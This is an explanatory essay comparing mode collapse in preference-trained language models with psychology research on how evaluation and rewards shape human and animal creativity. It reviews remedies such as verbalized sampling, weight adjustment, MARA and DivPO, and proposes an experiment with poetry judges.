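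Students tended to settle on one successful sequence and repeat it. When Schwartz later asked people to discover the rule behind the rewards in similar tasks, those who had practiced for rewards did worse than newcomers. Repeating one sequence had kept earning them rewards but had taught them little about the other sequences that would have worked.

Here the narrowing comes from a history of reward, as it does in a model. The students' reward didn't depend on anyone admiring their sequences, and they had no reason to fear an expert's opinion of their style. The result resembles one from GX-Chen and colleagues, who rewarded a language model equally for answering 1 or 2 and found that it nearly always ended up giving only one of the numbers. In both cases, each success earned its reward separately, and variety earned nothing extra.

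The resemblance exists partly because reinforcement learning took its central idea from research on how animals learn from rewards. But a student may repeat a sequence because it saves thought, or because one press too many would forfeit the reward. A language model repeats a common answer because training has made it more probable, and it need not remember any earlier success. Schwartz's task was also far simpler than writing a poem. A sequence of presses either works or fails, and the reward did not depend on how original any of the 70 was.

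In this comparison, people and models go through a similar process, in which rewarded behavior crowds out alternatives that would have done as well. This is awkward for the argument about expected evaluation, because the process can happen without anyone expecting to be evaluated. Amabile's students also had no chance to go through it, because each wrote one poem and gave it to the experimenter before anyone had rated it.

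### Judges who mark down novelty

Preference training also depends on what judges like, and several experiments suggest that people who evaluate ideas can judge new ones harshly. In *The Bias Against Creativity* (2012), Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo made some participants uncertain by telling them that a lottery would decide whether they received extra pay, then measured how readily participants associated creativity and practicality with pleasant or unpleasant words. The uncertain participants showed a bias against creativity on this test, even though they said they valued it.

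In a second experiment, the researchers used a short writing task to make some people less tolerant of uncertainty. These people gave lower creativity ratings to a proposal for a running shoe that used nanotechnology to keep the foot cool. So a judge may sincerely ask for creative work and still fail to recognize it. But the effect depended on the judge's state of mind, and the experiment used only one product idea.

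Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) found that experts with real funding to award gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, they randomly assigned 150 medical research proposals to 142 researchers to evaluate. Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own specialty, perhaps because specialists notice more flaws. The low scores for novel proposals may have been reasonable, since very novel research often fails and the evaluators could not know how the projects would turn out.

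The raters who compare a chatbot's answers have an easier job than these experts, but they may have similar tastes. The typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues measured is one sign of this, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore describes mode collapse as a problem with the data as well as the algorithm. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) raises the possibility that raters of very capable models might mark down correct answers they can't fully follow, and so discourage insights beyond their understanding.

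Judges who dislike novelty narrow output through selection, which is a different effect from the one in Amabile's experiments. A funding panel that rejects unusual proposals narrows a field even if no applicant is afraid to propose something unusual, because only the familiar projects go ahead. Preference training with such raters narrows a model's answers in the same way, and selection alone is enough to do this. Over time, applicants who see which proposals succeed may also start to write safer ones, and expected evaluation then adds to the effect of selection.

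## Whether a trained model's variety is lost or held back

When raters prefer familiar answers, training on their ratings changes the model, and the change remains after the rating ends. The effect of expected evaluation on people should wear off once the judging ends, although lost interest may return slowly. The right change of circumstances will bring back a trained model's variety if it was held back, but not if it was lost.

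Recovering a model's variety would not by itself show that the model is like a student who expects judges. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine its response to every request. Training can make an unusual joke very rare after one request and leave it common after another. The comparison with people holds only if the variety returns because the judge is gone.

### Asking for several answers at once

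Zhang and colleagues developed verbalized sampling, a method that changes only the request. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes and the probability of each. The researchers reason that a narrowed model gives the most likely response to any request, which is a stock joke when the user asks for one joke, but a varied set when the user asks for several with probabilities. That set should resemble the range of jokes that the base model learned.

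The researchers used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, and collected 30 answers to each prompt. Their diversity score is the mean pairwise distance in meaning, written as a percentage and averaged over several models:

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

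Verbalized sampling raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level for single answers. But asking for a plain list, without probabilities, produced 59% to 89% of that gain, so asking for probabilities added the smaller part. People also rated how different pairs of answers were on a four-point scale. Their ratings for jokes followed the same pattern, averaging 1.83 for single answers, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. For stories, a plain list made almost no difference (2.76, against 2.74 for single answers), while a list with probabilities scored 3.06.

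Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on Tulu 3, a family of open models with a published copy from each stage of training. The base model scored 22.5% for diversity. After DPO, the model scored 5.3% when asked for single answers and about 15% with verbalized sampling. The method therefore recovered about 10 of the roughly 17 points lost in training, or 56%. The researchers report that it recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity, but that figure includes the 24% that the trained model had without the method.

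A list can also be varied simply because the model avoids repetition. Suppose a model asked for one joke produces the same joke 95% of the time, a second joke 4% of the time and a third 1% of the time. If we ask for three jokes and the model doesn't repeat any, the list will contain all three, even though the probabilities for a single request haven't changed. Verbalized sampling is therefore good evidence that training has not erased the other jokes, but a user who asks for one joke will still usually get the same one.

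Mean pairwise distance can also exaggerate the recovery. If a model gave the same five jokes in every list, six lists would contain 30 jokes, and 83% of the possible pairs would be two different jokes. The score would be high even though the model had produced only five distinct jokes.

Another test suggests that the stated probabilities do add information. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state, and compared the answers with how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. For GPT-4.1, the KL divergence from the web text was 0.54 for single answers and 0.14 for the probabilities it stated. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 0.76 and 0.15. So the models had kept fairly accurate information about which states are mentioned often. However, a person who always names Texas may also know roughly how often other people mention Ohio, and that knowledge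 doesn't make her own answers more varied.

### A plain list does as well

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared verbalized sampling with asking the model to list every answer it could produce. Their score adds up the quality of the distinct answers and divides the sum by the best possible total, so repeated answers add nothing. They collected up to 200 answers to each of 92 open-ended requests.

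The plain list scored 26.1% with Llama 8B and 24.8% with GPT-4o. Adding a request for probabilities lowered these scores to 23.8% and 19.6%. With the original wording of verbalized sampling, asking for probabilities raised the score by less than one point. That wording did worse than the plain list with or without the request.

This result contradicts the table above less than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues asked for five answers at a time, whereas Liu and colleagues asked for as many as possible and counted only distinct ones. In both studies, most or all of the benefit came from asking for several answers. There is weaker evidence that stated probabilities restore what the base model learned.

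In another test by Liu and colleagues, 50 answers from a randomly chosen model included about 14 distinct ones when the model gave them one at a time and about 28 when it listed them. But average quality was lower for listed answers, at 3.7 on a ten-point scale compared with 4.9, and answers late in a list tended to be worse than early ones. People who stop holding ideas back should also produce more weak ideas. The models' listed answers were also much shorter, though, which could explain the lower quality even if the models had not been holding anything back.

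### Answering without written reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the written reasoning of the Olmo 3 Think models itself pushes them toward the same few answers. They started each response with an empty reasoning section, so the model went straight to its answer. They did this with the Think models from all three stages of post-training and kept the tasks and measurements the same.

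The answers remained about as similar as before. The largest gains the researchers single out were 0.046 in mean pairwise distance for stories and 0.025 for an instruction-following test, each only about a seventh of what training had removed. But accuracy fell by 8% to 32%, depending on the task. On two sets of math problems, the final answers contradicted one another more often, which the researchers attribute to a wider range of wrong answers.

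The test is relevant to expected evaluation because a model could use written reasoning to work out what a grader wants. If the narrowing had depended on such reasoning, removing the reasoning should have made the answers more varied. A model might still adjust to a grader without writing anything down, so the result rules out only the idea that the narrowing depends on written reasoning about the grader.

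This test supports the claim that the written reasoning is not what makes the answers alike. Karouzos and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that the loss of variety "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", that is, just by changing how people use a finished model. They also cite work by Verine and colleagues, who found that a higher sampling temperature doesn't recover the loss. But removing the reasoning is only one of many such changes, and Karouzos and colleagues never asked a model for a list.

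The two sets of results are compatible once we look at what each team changed:

| | Verbalized sampling | Suppressed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | The request | The steps before the answer |
| Could the model see its other answers? | Yes, within each list | No |
| Models followed through training | Tulu 3, 70 billion weights | Olmo 3, 7 billion weights |
| Change in diversity | Large | Almost none |

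Both teams found that a trained model gives similar answers when it is given the same request for one answer many times. They disagree about whether users can change this, and the lists are the better evidence on that point because they produced more distinct answers. Zhang and colleagues also found that larger models gained more from verbalized sampling than smaller ones, so the small Olmo 3 models might benefit less. *PRISM* (2026) concludes more cautiously from the suppressed-reasoning test that training data and learned weights can contribute to the loss, along with the way answers are sampled.

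Asking a model for five jokes brings out more variety without involving a judge or signaling that evaluation is off. A student who expects judges would also produce more variety if the experimenter asked her for five poems. The model's variety is held back only in the sense that the usual request rarely brings it out.

### Changing the weights directly

If training has left unusual answers in the weights, a small adjustment to the weights might make those answers common again. Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) tried this in *CreativityNeuro* on six post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They gave each model pairs of contrasting instructions, such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise". They roughly estimated how much each weight contributed by multiplying its size by the strength of the signal passing through it. They then took the weights that ranked high for the creative instructions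 but not for the others, and multiplied them by a constant slightly above one.

The method needs no example answers or further training. On a test where the task is to name ten words as different in meaning as possible, it raised the models' scores by up to 14 percentile points relative to people. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers used the same test to choose the best settings for each model.

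They then kept those settings for two other tasks, which makes the results more convincing. In one, the models suggested creative uses for everyday objects, and in the other they invented game show challenges. A total of 720 people rated answers from the original and adjusted models without knowing which model wrote each one. The adjusted models' uses scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on originality and 0.43 higher on surprise, but lower on usefulness. Their challenges scored 0.40 higher on originality and 0.24 higher on creativity. The adjusted models also repeated themselves less on all three tasks.

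These models got no new text to learn from, so their more original answers must have come from what the weights already contained. But Schapiro and colleagues didn't test the corresponding base models, so the adjustment may have either restored variety that post-training had suppressed or pushed the models toward answers that the base models also rarely gave. The researchers also found evidence that the weights involved in divergent thinking overlap with those involved in factual reasoning, so creativity may not be a separate ability that can be switched back on.

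Changing a model's internal signals while it writes, known as steering, can have a similar effect without altering the weights. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B as it listed uses for a brick and improvements to a stapler. Across these two tasks and two economic games, steering often worked better than simple instructions, but its advantage shrank when the instructions included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. Better instructions may therefore achieve much of what steering does.

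### Promises and threats to a finished model

A more direct test of the comparison with people would keep the task the same and change only what the model is told about the consequences. Nahum and colleagues came close to this when they tested incentives. Each model did every task once on its own and once after each of ten short passages. Some passages offered money, invoked a competition or a larger purpose, or gave encouragement. Others used guilt, threatened punishment or a loss of money, or called the task futile or meaningless. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 7 on creativity and six other qualities, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

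The average ratings for four of the five models show how little the passages helped:

| Passage | GPT-4o | GPT-4o Mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.77 | 5.65 | 5.28 | 5.11 |
| Competition | 5.68 | 5.63 | 5.28 | 5.04 |
| $1,000 reward | 5.48 | 5.56 | 5.00 | 5.01 |
| Larger purpose | 5.64 | 5.55 | 5.25 | 5.03 |
| Threat of punishment | 5.32 | 5.42 | 3.75 | 4.99 |
| Task is meaningless | 5.16 | 4.94 | 4.95 | 5.01 |

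None of the ten passages reliably improved the work of these four models. The threat of punishment raised GPT-4o's reported motivation from 82 to 96 out of 100, but its answers got worse. A defender of the comparison between people and models could see this as outside pressure making a model more motivated and its work worse.

One simpler explanation is length. The threat also shortened GPT-4o's answers by about a quarter and Llama's by more than 40%, and a short answer may lose marks for effort and detail. Another is that almost any irrelevant passage may distract a model a little. Encouragement and a larger purpose, which the researchers meant to appeal to intrinsic motivation, also lowered GPT-4o's ratings slightly, although in Amabile's theory they should have helped or at least done no harm.

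Competition, probably the closest of the ten to expected evaluation, changed the average rating by less than 0.1 points in all five models. But Nahum and colleagues don't report creativity separately for each passage. They also collected only one answer per task under each condition, so we can't tell from their data whether a promise or threat made repeated answers more alike.

### An experiment with judges and training stages

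The experiments that told models about observers or expert reviewers leave the same gap. A better experiment would give Amabile's instructions to a model family with a published copy from each stage of training, such as Olmo 3 or Tulu 3.

Each model would write many five-line poems on joy and on perhaps 20 other topics, every one in a fresh conversation. The requests would be identical except for one passage, which would come in three versions:

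- Ten poets will judge the poem's content, and the writer will receive a copy of their evaluation.
- Nobody will judge the poem.
- A passage of the same length describes something irrelevant, such as the paper on which the poem will appear.

The irrelevant passage is needed because the results with encouragement suggest that extra text can affect a model regardless of content. Each version should come in several wordings, so that the result doesn't depend on one phrase. Because base models don't reliably follow instructions, all the models should get the request in the same form, for example as the opening of a document about a poetry study.

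Poets who don't know where the poems came from would rate single poems for creativity and, separately, for technical quality. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two conditions, the experimenter would need about 100 rated poems in each. Measuring variety requires no poets, so it could use many more poems. The experimenter would calculate the Vendi score, V, for the valid poems on each topic, then compare how much the mention of judges reduces it in two versions of the model:

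D = ln(V_after, no judge / V_after, judge) − ln(V_before, no judge / V_before, judge)

"Before" and "after" refer to the copies from just before and just after preference training. Comparing the base model with the final model instead would mix in the effects of supervised fine-tuning. Suppose judges reduce the effective number of poems from 3.2 to 3.0 before preference training and from 2.6 to 1.8 after it. D is then about 0.30, which means that preference training has made the model more sensitive to judges. The possible results would support different conclusions:

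| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Judges make no difference to either version | The narrowing doesn't depend on expected evaluation |
| Judges narrow both versions equally | Both imitate the way people write for judges |
| Judges narrow the later version more | Preference training has strengthened a response to being judged |
| Poems regain most of their lost variety when nobody will judge | Expected evaluation was holding much of the variety back |
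| Creativity ratings fall but variety doesn't | The model resembles Amabile's students, but its output hasn't narrowed |

The experimenter could also cancel the evaluation partway through a conversation. After the model has written one poem for the judges, the experimenter would ask for another, and in half of the conversations would first tell the model that the judging is cancelled. The second poem would probably differ from the first in both groups, since the model can see what it has already written. Only a larger change in the group told about the cancellation would be evidence that the expectation of being judged had mattered.

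## What happens when originality itself is rewarded

Researchers can test whether evaluation affects creative work by removing it, or by keeping it and changing what it rewards. Rewarding originality should narrow creative work if being judged does so whatever the criterion, but should broaden it if the narrowing comes from judges who favor safe work. Psychologists have argued about this for decades, and researchers who change a language model's reward now face the same question.

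### The dispute over rewards

By the 1990s, many psychologists and teachers believed that rewards damage creativity. One guide for teachers listed marshmallows among the harmful rewards. In a typical experiment from 1986, Amabile, Hennessey and Grossman let schoolchildren use a camera if they agreed to make collages and stories afterwards. Judges rated these children's work as less creative than the work of children who did the same activities but were not offered the camera as a reward.

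In *Detrimental Effects of Reward* (1996), Eisenberger and Cameron objected that such experiments reward the wrong thing. The children earned the camera by agreeing to take part, so they got it even if their collage was dull. Mehta, a researcher quoted by the University of Illinois, similarly complains that most participants in the older experiments were children and that nobody specifically told them the reward was for being creative.

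In Eisenberger's theory, effort feels unpleasant, but it becomes less so when people are rewarded for working hard. They are then more willing to put effort into other tasks. Coming up with varied ideas takes more effort than giving a single obvious one, so the theory predicts that people should be more original later if they are rewarded for varied ideas, and less original if they are rewarded for easy work.

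Eisenberger and Selbst tested this on children in 1994. Some had to make six different words from each jumble of letters, while others had to make only one. Within each group, some children earned no money, some a small amount and some a large amount, which the experimenter stacked in plain sight. The experimenter told all the children what the task required and said "correct" whenever they succeeded, so the unpaid children had the same information as the others. Every child then got a page of empty circles to turn into drawings. A drawing scored higher if fewer children had drawn the same thing.

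A small payment for six words made the children's later drawings more original, and a small payment for one word made them less original. A large payment had neither effect. In a second experiment, the experimenter gave all the children a large payment but put it out of sight for some of them. When the money was out of sight, the large payment had the same effects as the small one, which suggests that seeing a large payment distracts children from what they are doing.

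The reward had opposite effects depending on what it was for, so it is hard to argue that rewards always harm creativity. But a word is either right or wrong, so these children had no reason to worry about an expert's taste. Under Amabile's revised theory, rewards can help when they confirm a person's competence, so her position in 1996 was closer to Eisenberger's than the tone of the dispute suggests.

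Both sides also used meta-analyses of intrinsic motivation, which experimenters often measure by how long people continue with an activity after the rewards stop. Eisenberger and Cameron report a reliable drop only for rewards given just for taking part (d = −0.29). For rewards that depended on quality, the drop was −0.13 and not significant, and people said they liked the task more. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999), which covers 128 studies, reports a significant drop of −0.28 for performance-based rewards. The −0.13 and −0.28 estimates are compatible, because the −0.13 comes from only eight studies and its margin of error, −0.34 to 0.06, includes −0.28.

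Neither estimate measures creativity, and motivation doesn't always predict it. In *The Effects of Reward Schemes, Individualism-Collectivism, and Intrinsic Motivation* (Eisenberg, 2001), 340 students worked in small teams under three reward schemes. Rewarding individual performance produced more intrinsic motivation than rewarding team performance or giving rewards that didn't depend on performance. Yet the teams whose members were rewarded individually wrote the least creative advertising slogans.

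### Pay or information

Byron and Khazanchi's 2012 meta-analysis supports Eisenberger on the main point. They conclude that rewarding people for being creative can make them more creative, because the reward signals that creativity is valued and directs their effort toward it. If the signal explains the increase, telling people to be creative might be enough.

*Testing Conditions and Creative Performance* (Said-Metwaly, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2019) combined 38 studies that compared standard instructions with explicit instructions to be creative. The explicit instructions raised originality by 0.83 standard deviations, so a person who received them would score higher than a person who didn't about 72% of the time. The number of ideas did not change (0.02). Flexibility, the variety of categories the ideas fell into, seemed to fall (−0.85), but the estimate is too uncertain to show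 a real change.

The gain in originality is probably smaller than 0.83. Said-Metwaly and colleagues found signs that studies with large effects were more likely to be published, and the estimate fell to between 0.70 and 0.74 when they removed extreme results. Among college students, the group that psychologists test most, the estimate was 0.50 and not statistically significant. Still, many people apparently have more original ideas than they offer when nobody asks for originality. This fits the explanation that people guess what the judge wants. It also means that an experiment on rewards must give the paid and unpaid groups the same instructions.

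Aselage (2005), in *Incremental Effects of Reward on Intrinsic Interest and Creativity*, tested a reward for creativity with 405 students, who each had 12 minutes to write ten creative titles for a story about a kernel of popcorn. All knew that judges would compare their titles with those of earlier participants. Half also received a ten-dollar bill, which they could keep only if their titles were better than 80% of the earlier ones.

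The threat of losing the money raised the average creativity rating from 1.75 to 1.80 on a five-point scale. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations and barely reached statistical significance. Aselage assigned whole sessions of 20 to 25 students to one condition or the other, so even a slight similarity between titles from the same session would make the result nonsignificant. The two judges were undergraduates, and the reliability of their ratings was 0.64, below the usual minimum for this kind of judging.

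The students' feelings are more informative. Those who could lose the money felt more pressure to perform, but they also felt freer and found the task more interesting. If outside pressure harmed creativity by displacing interest, we would expect their interest to have fallen. However, the experiment had no group without judges, so we can't tell whether students who expect judges to look for creativity do better or worse than students who expect no judgment. The gain from a reward may also come late. In another experiment, performance-based pay had no effect on highly creative ideas at first but increased creativity ten days later.

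Cui, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Do real or hypothetical rewards facilitate creative performance?*, varied both the size of a reward and whether people would really receive it. Participants solved word problems like those in the Remote Associates Test and problems in which they had to break up a familiar pattern and rearrange it. Large hypothetical rewards led to worse performance than the other rewards. But hypothetical rewards helped with new pattern problems that required rearrangement, while real rewards made people more persistent. These problems have correct solutions, so the experiment provides little evidence about variety. It does add to the evidence that larger rewards aren't always better and that different kinds of creative problem benefit from different rewards.

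### Pigeons that earned food by varying

In 1985, Page and Neuringer rewarded pigeons for variation itself. Each pigeon made eight pecks across two keys and received food only if the sequence differed from its recent ones. The pigeons learned to vary their sequences, and they repeated themselves much more when food came just as often but no longer depended on variation. Schwartz concluded from his button-pressing experiment that reinforcement can produce little except repetition of whatever works, but the students in that experiment gained nothing by varying their sequences.

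Neuringer and Jensen conclude in *The Predictably Unpredictable Operant* that animals can learn to repeat or vary their behavior, depending on which is rewarded. Experimenters can reinforce a particular level of variability, up to behavior that looks nearly random. People also become less predictable when they are rewarded for it. So reward doesn't necessarily lead to repetition, and Schwartz's result depended on his rule for giving rewards.

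Random behavior isn't creative. An older experiment came closer to creativity by rewarding porpoises for movements they had not made before. The porpoises produced new movements, but they developed a habit of going through their familiar ones first. Eisenberger and Cameron therefore doubt that the porpoises had learned to be creative.

These experiments rewarded variety across responses, while Aselage's rewarded each title on its own. A student could earn her ten dollars with ten titles that all made the same clever pun, but a pigeon that kept repeating one unusual sequence would stop getting food. The difference matters even more for a language model, which may answer the same request millions of times.

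### Rewarding a model for original answers

Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Training Emergent Joint Associations*, rewarded language models for the qualities that psychologists score in tests of divergent thinking. Other language models used checklists to grade the associations in each answer on how unusual they were, how many there were, how many subjects they covered and how fully the answer developed them. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring answers more probable.

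The training improved three models' scores on a storytelling test by 9.8% to 13.4%. Two of them also got better at writing programs, by 7.2% and 8.3%, while the third got 1.5% worse. The reward correlated fairly well with people's ratings of creativity (r = 0.78), but a language model also scored the storytelling test and may share the graders' preferences. Singh and colleagues measured the range of associations within a story, not the range of stories a model writes for the same request, so a model could still repeat one story with varied associations every time.

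A related method, from Ismayilzada and colleagues (2025), adds originality to preference training. According to Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, it rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. A simplified example shows what such a reward can and can't do. Suppose a model is equally likely to tell a stock joke, with a usefulness of 0.8 and a novelty of 0.1, or a strange one, with a usefulness of 0.7 and a novelty of 0.5:

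| Reward | Stock joke | Strange joke | Odds after ideal training, with β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness only | 0.80 | 0.70 | About 22,000 to 1 for the stock joke |
| Usefulness plus half of novelty | 0.85 | 0.95 | About 22,000 to 1 for the strange joke |

The new reward changes which joke the model repeats, but the model is just as repetitive as before, because the strange joke's novelty score stays at 0.5 however often the model tells it. To keep the output varied, the reward has to depend on how often the model gives each answer.

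### Raising the reward of rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues developed a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which works backwards from the distribution they want. Under the standard objective, two answers end up equally likely if

r(1) + β ln b(1) = r(2) + β ln b(2)

where r is the reward, b is the probability in the starting model and β is the weight of the KL penalty. MARA changes the rewards so that this holds for all good answers:

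1. Decide how high a reward an answer needs to count as good.
2. Pick a good answer z that the starting model gives often, as an anchor.
3. Give every other good answer y the reward r(z) + β ln[b(z)/b(y)].
4. Leave the rewards of all other answers as they are, and train as usual.

If a good joke is 15 times rarer than the anchor and β is 0.1, its reward is 0.1 × ln 15, or about 0.27, higher than the anchor's. The extra reward exactly offsets the joke's lower starting probability. GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA made the outputs of language models and a molecule-design model more diverse without reducing quality.

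A drawback of the method is that it makes good answers equally likely even if some are better than others. If a developer sets a low threshold for what counts as good, many mediocre jokes will each be as likely as an excellent one. The method also equalizes probability across texts rather than ideas, so a joke with a hundred acceptable wordings would come up a hundred times as often as a joke with only one.

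Inverse probability scaling, the correction Sinha and colleagues tried on puzzles, uses the model's current probabilities instead of the starting model's. It divides each answer's reward by that answer's share of the group of attempts. If eight of ten attempts are the mugging joke and two are another joke, and both earn a reward of 1, the adjusted rewards are 1.25 and 5. As the second joke becomes more common, its advantage shrinks. A floor on the divisor keeps very rare answers from getting enormous rewards.

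Without a KL penalty, the adjustment changes the equation for the logit zᵢ, the number from which the model computes the probability pᵢ of answer i:

dzᵢ/dt = rᵢ − pᵢ Σ rₖ

The logit stops changing when pᵢ equals rᵢ / Σ rₖ, so each answer's probability matches its share of the total reward. Three jokes with rewards of 1, 1 and 0.5 would end up with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Unlike MARA, this method keeps better answers more common than worse ones.

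Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions. With standard training, the program ended up mostly in one region, while the corrected version reached all four. The correction reduced the distance between the program's results and the intended distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid with 16 such regions, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

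Proportional shares can work badly when there are many poor answers. If a model can produce three jokes with a reward of 1 each and 300 weak ones with a reward of 0.01 each, the weak jokes make up half of its output. The method also needs a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. Without one, every story in a group counts as unique, all the rewards grow by the same factor, and the correction has no effect. Stories are therefore harder to handle than the grids and puzzles on which Sinha and colleagues tested the method.

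### Choosing rare answers as the preferred ones

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), by Lanchantin and colleagues, similarly adapts DPO, changing only how the training pairs are chosen. The developer has the model give several answers to a request, scores their quality, and then marks a rare answer that passes a quality threshold as preferred and a common, low-quality one as rejected. If the developer never collects new pairs, though, a joke that was rare when the pairs were made could become the model's stock joke.

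*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) compares DivPO with MoDA, in which one model answers the same request under six labels, such as "You are role 3". Each answer earns a quality reward and, if it is good enough, a diversity reward based on its distance from the most similar of the other five. Five identical answers therefore earn no diversity reward, even if the sixth is very different.

The quality threshold comes from five answers that the original model gave to the same request. Without it, a model could earn the diversity reward by giving irrelevant answers. It could also switch languages or write at great length, so MoDA subtracts points for both.

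When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the original model named 18 different shades, and the trained model named 40. Across four sets of tasks in writing and scientific ideas, a measure of distance in meaning rose by 156% and the effective number of answers rose by 94%. The trained model also scored higher than the best version of DivPO on both measures, with a distance in meaning of 0.482 compared with 0.274 and an effective number of 4.4 compared with 2.86. Its accuracy on tests of general ability was 10.3 percentage points higher than the original model's and 7 points higher than DivPO's.

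Much of this variety depends on the labels. Without them, the user gets the model's standard behavior, which is useful for questions with one right answer. The method therefore trains a model to respond differently in different roles, which isn't quite the same as training one writer to have more ideas.

### Similar remedies and different causes

Researchers have rewarded two different things, in people and animals as well as in models:

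| | Original single works | A varied set |
|---|---|---|
| People and animals | Titles for the popcorn story | Six words from one jumble, pigeons' sequences |
| Language models | High scores for novelty and surprise | MARA, inverse probability scaling, DivPO, MoDA |

In each case, the reward produced at least some of the originality it was meant to encourage. This is good evidence against the idea that judgment narrows creative work whatever the criteria. The women in Amabile's 1979 experiment who expected evaluation and had instructions for making a creative collage are another counterexample. A defender of the analogy can still argue that judgment by conservative criteria narrows both people's work and models' output.

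That version is easier to defend but is much less informative about mechanism. Anything that learns from rewards will change when the rewards change, including pigeons, which can't expect to be judged by art experts. The experiments with pigeons and jumbled letters, like Schwartz's, resemble preference training more than expected evaluation. Instructions to be creative, by contrast, immediately change what people produce, without any history of reward.

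Reward size is a better test of a shared mechanism, and the two cases respond to it differently. In the RLHF formula, scaling up all the rewards moves the model further toward higher-reward outputs. For the children, a larger payment in plain sight removed the effect, whether it was for six words or for one. Eisenberger attributes this to distraction, which has no counterpart in the formula.

We also don't know whether people's ideas become more alike when they compete to be original, as a model's outputs can. Aselage's students wrote about 4,000 titles for the same story, but the judges rated only how creative each title was. If many of the students who could lose ten dollars used the same pun about popcorn, their titles could have earned higher ratings while being less varied as a set.
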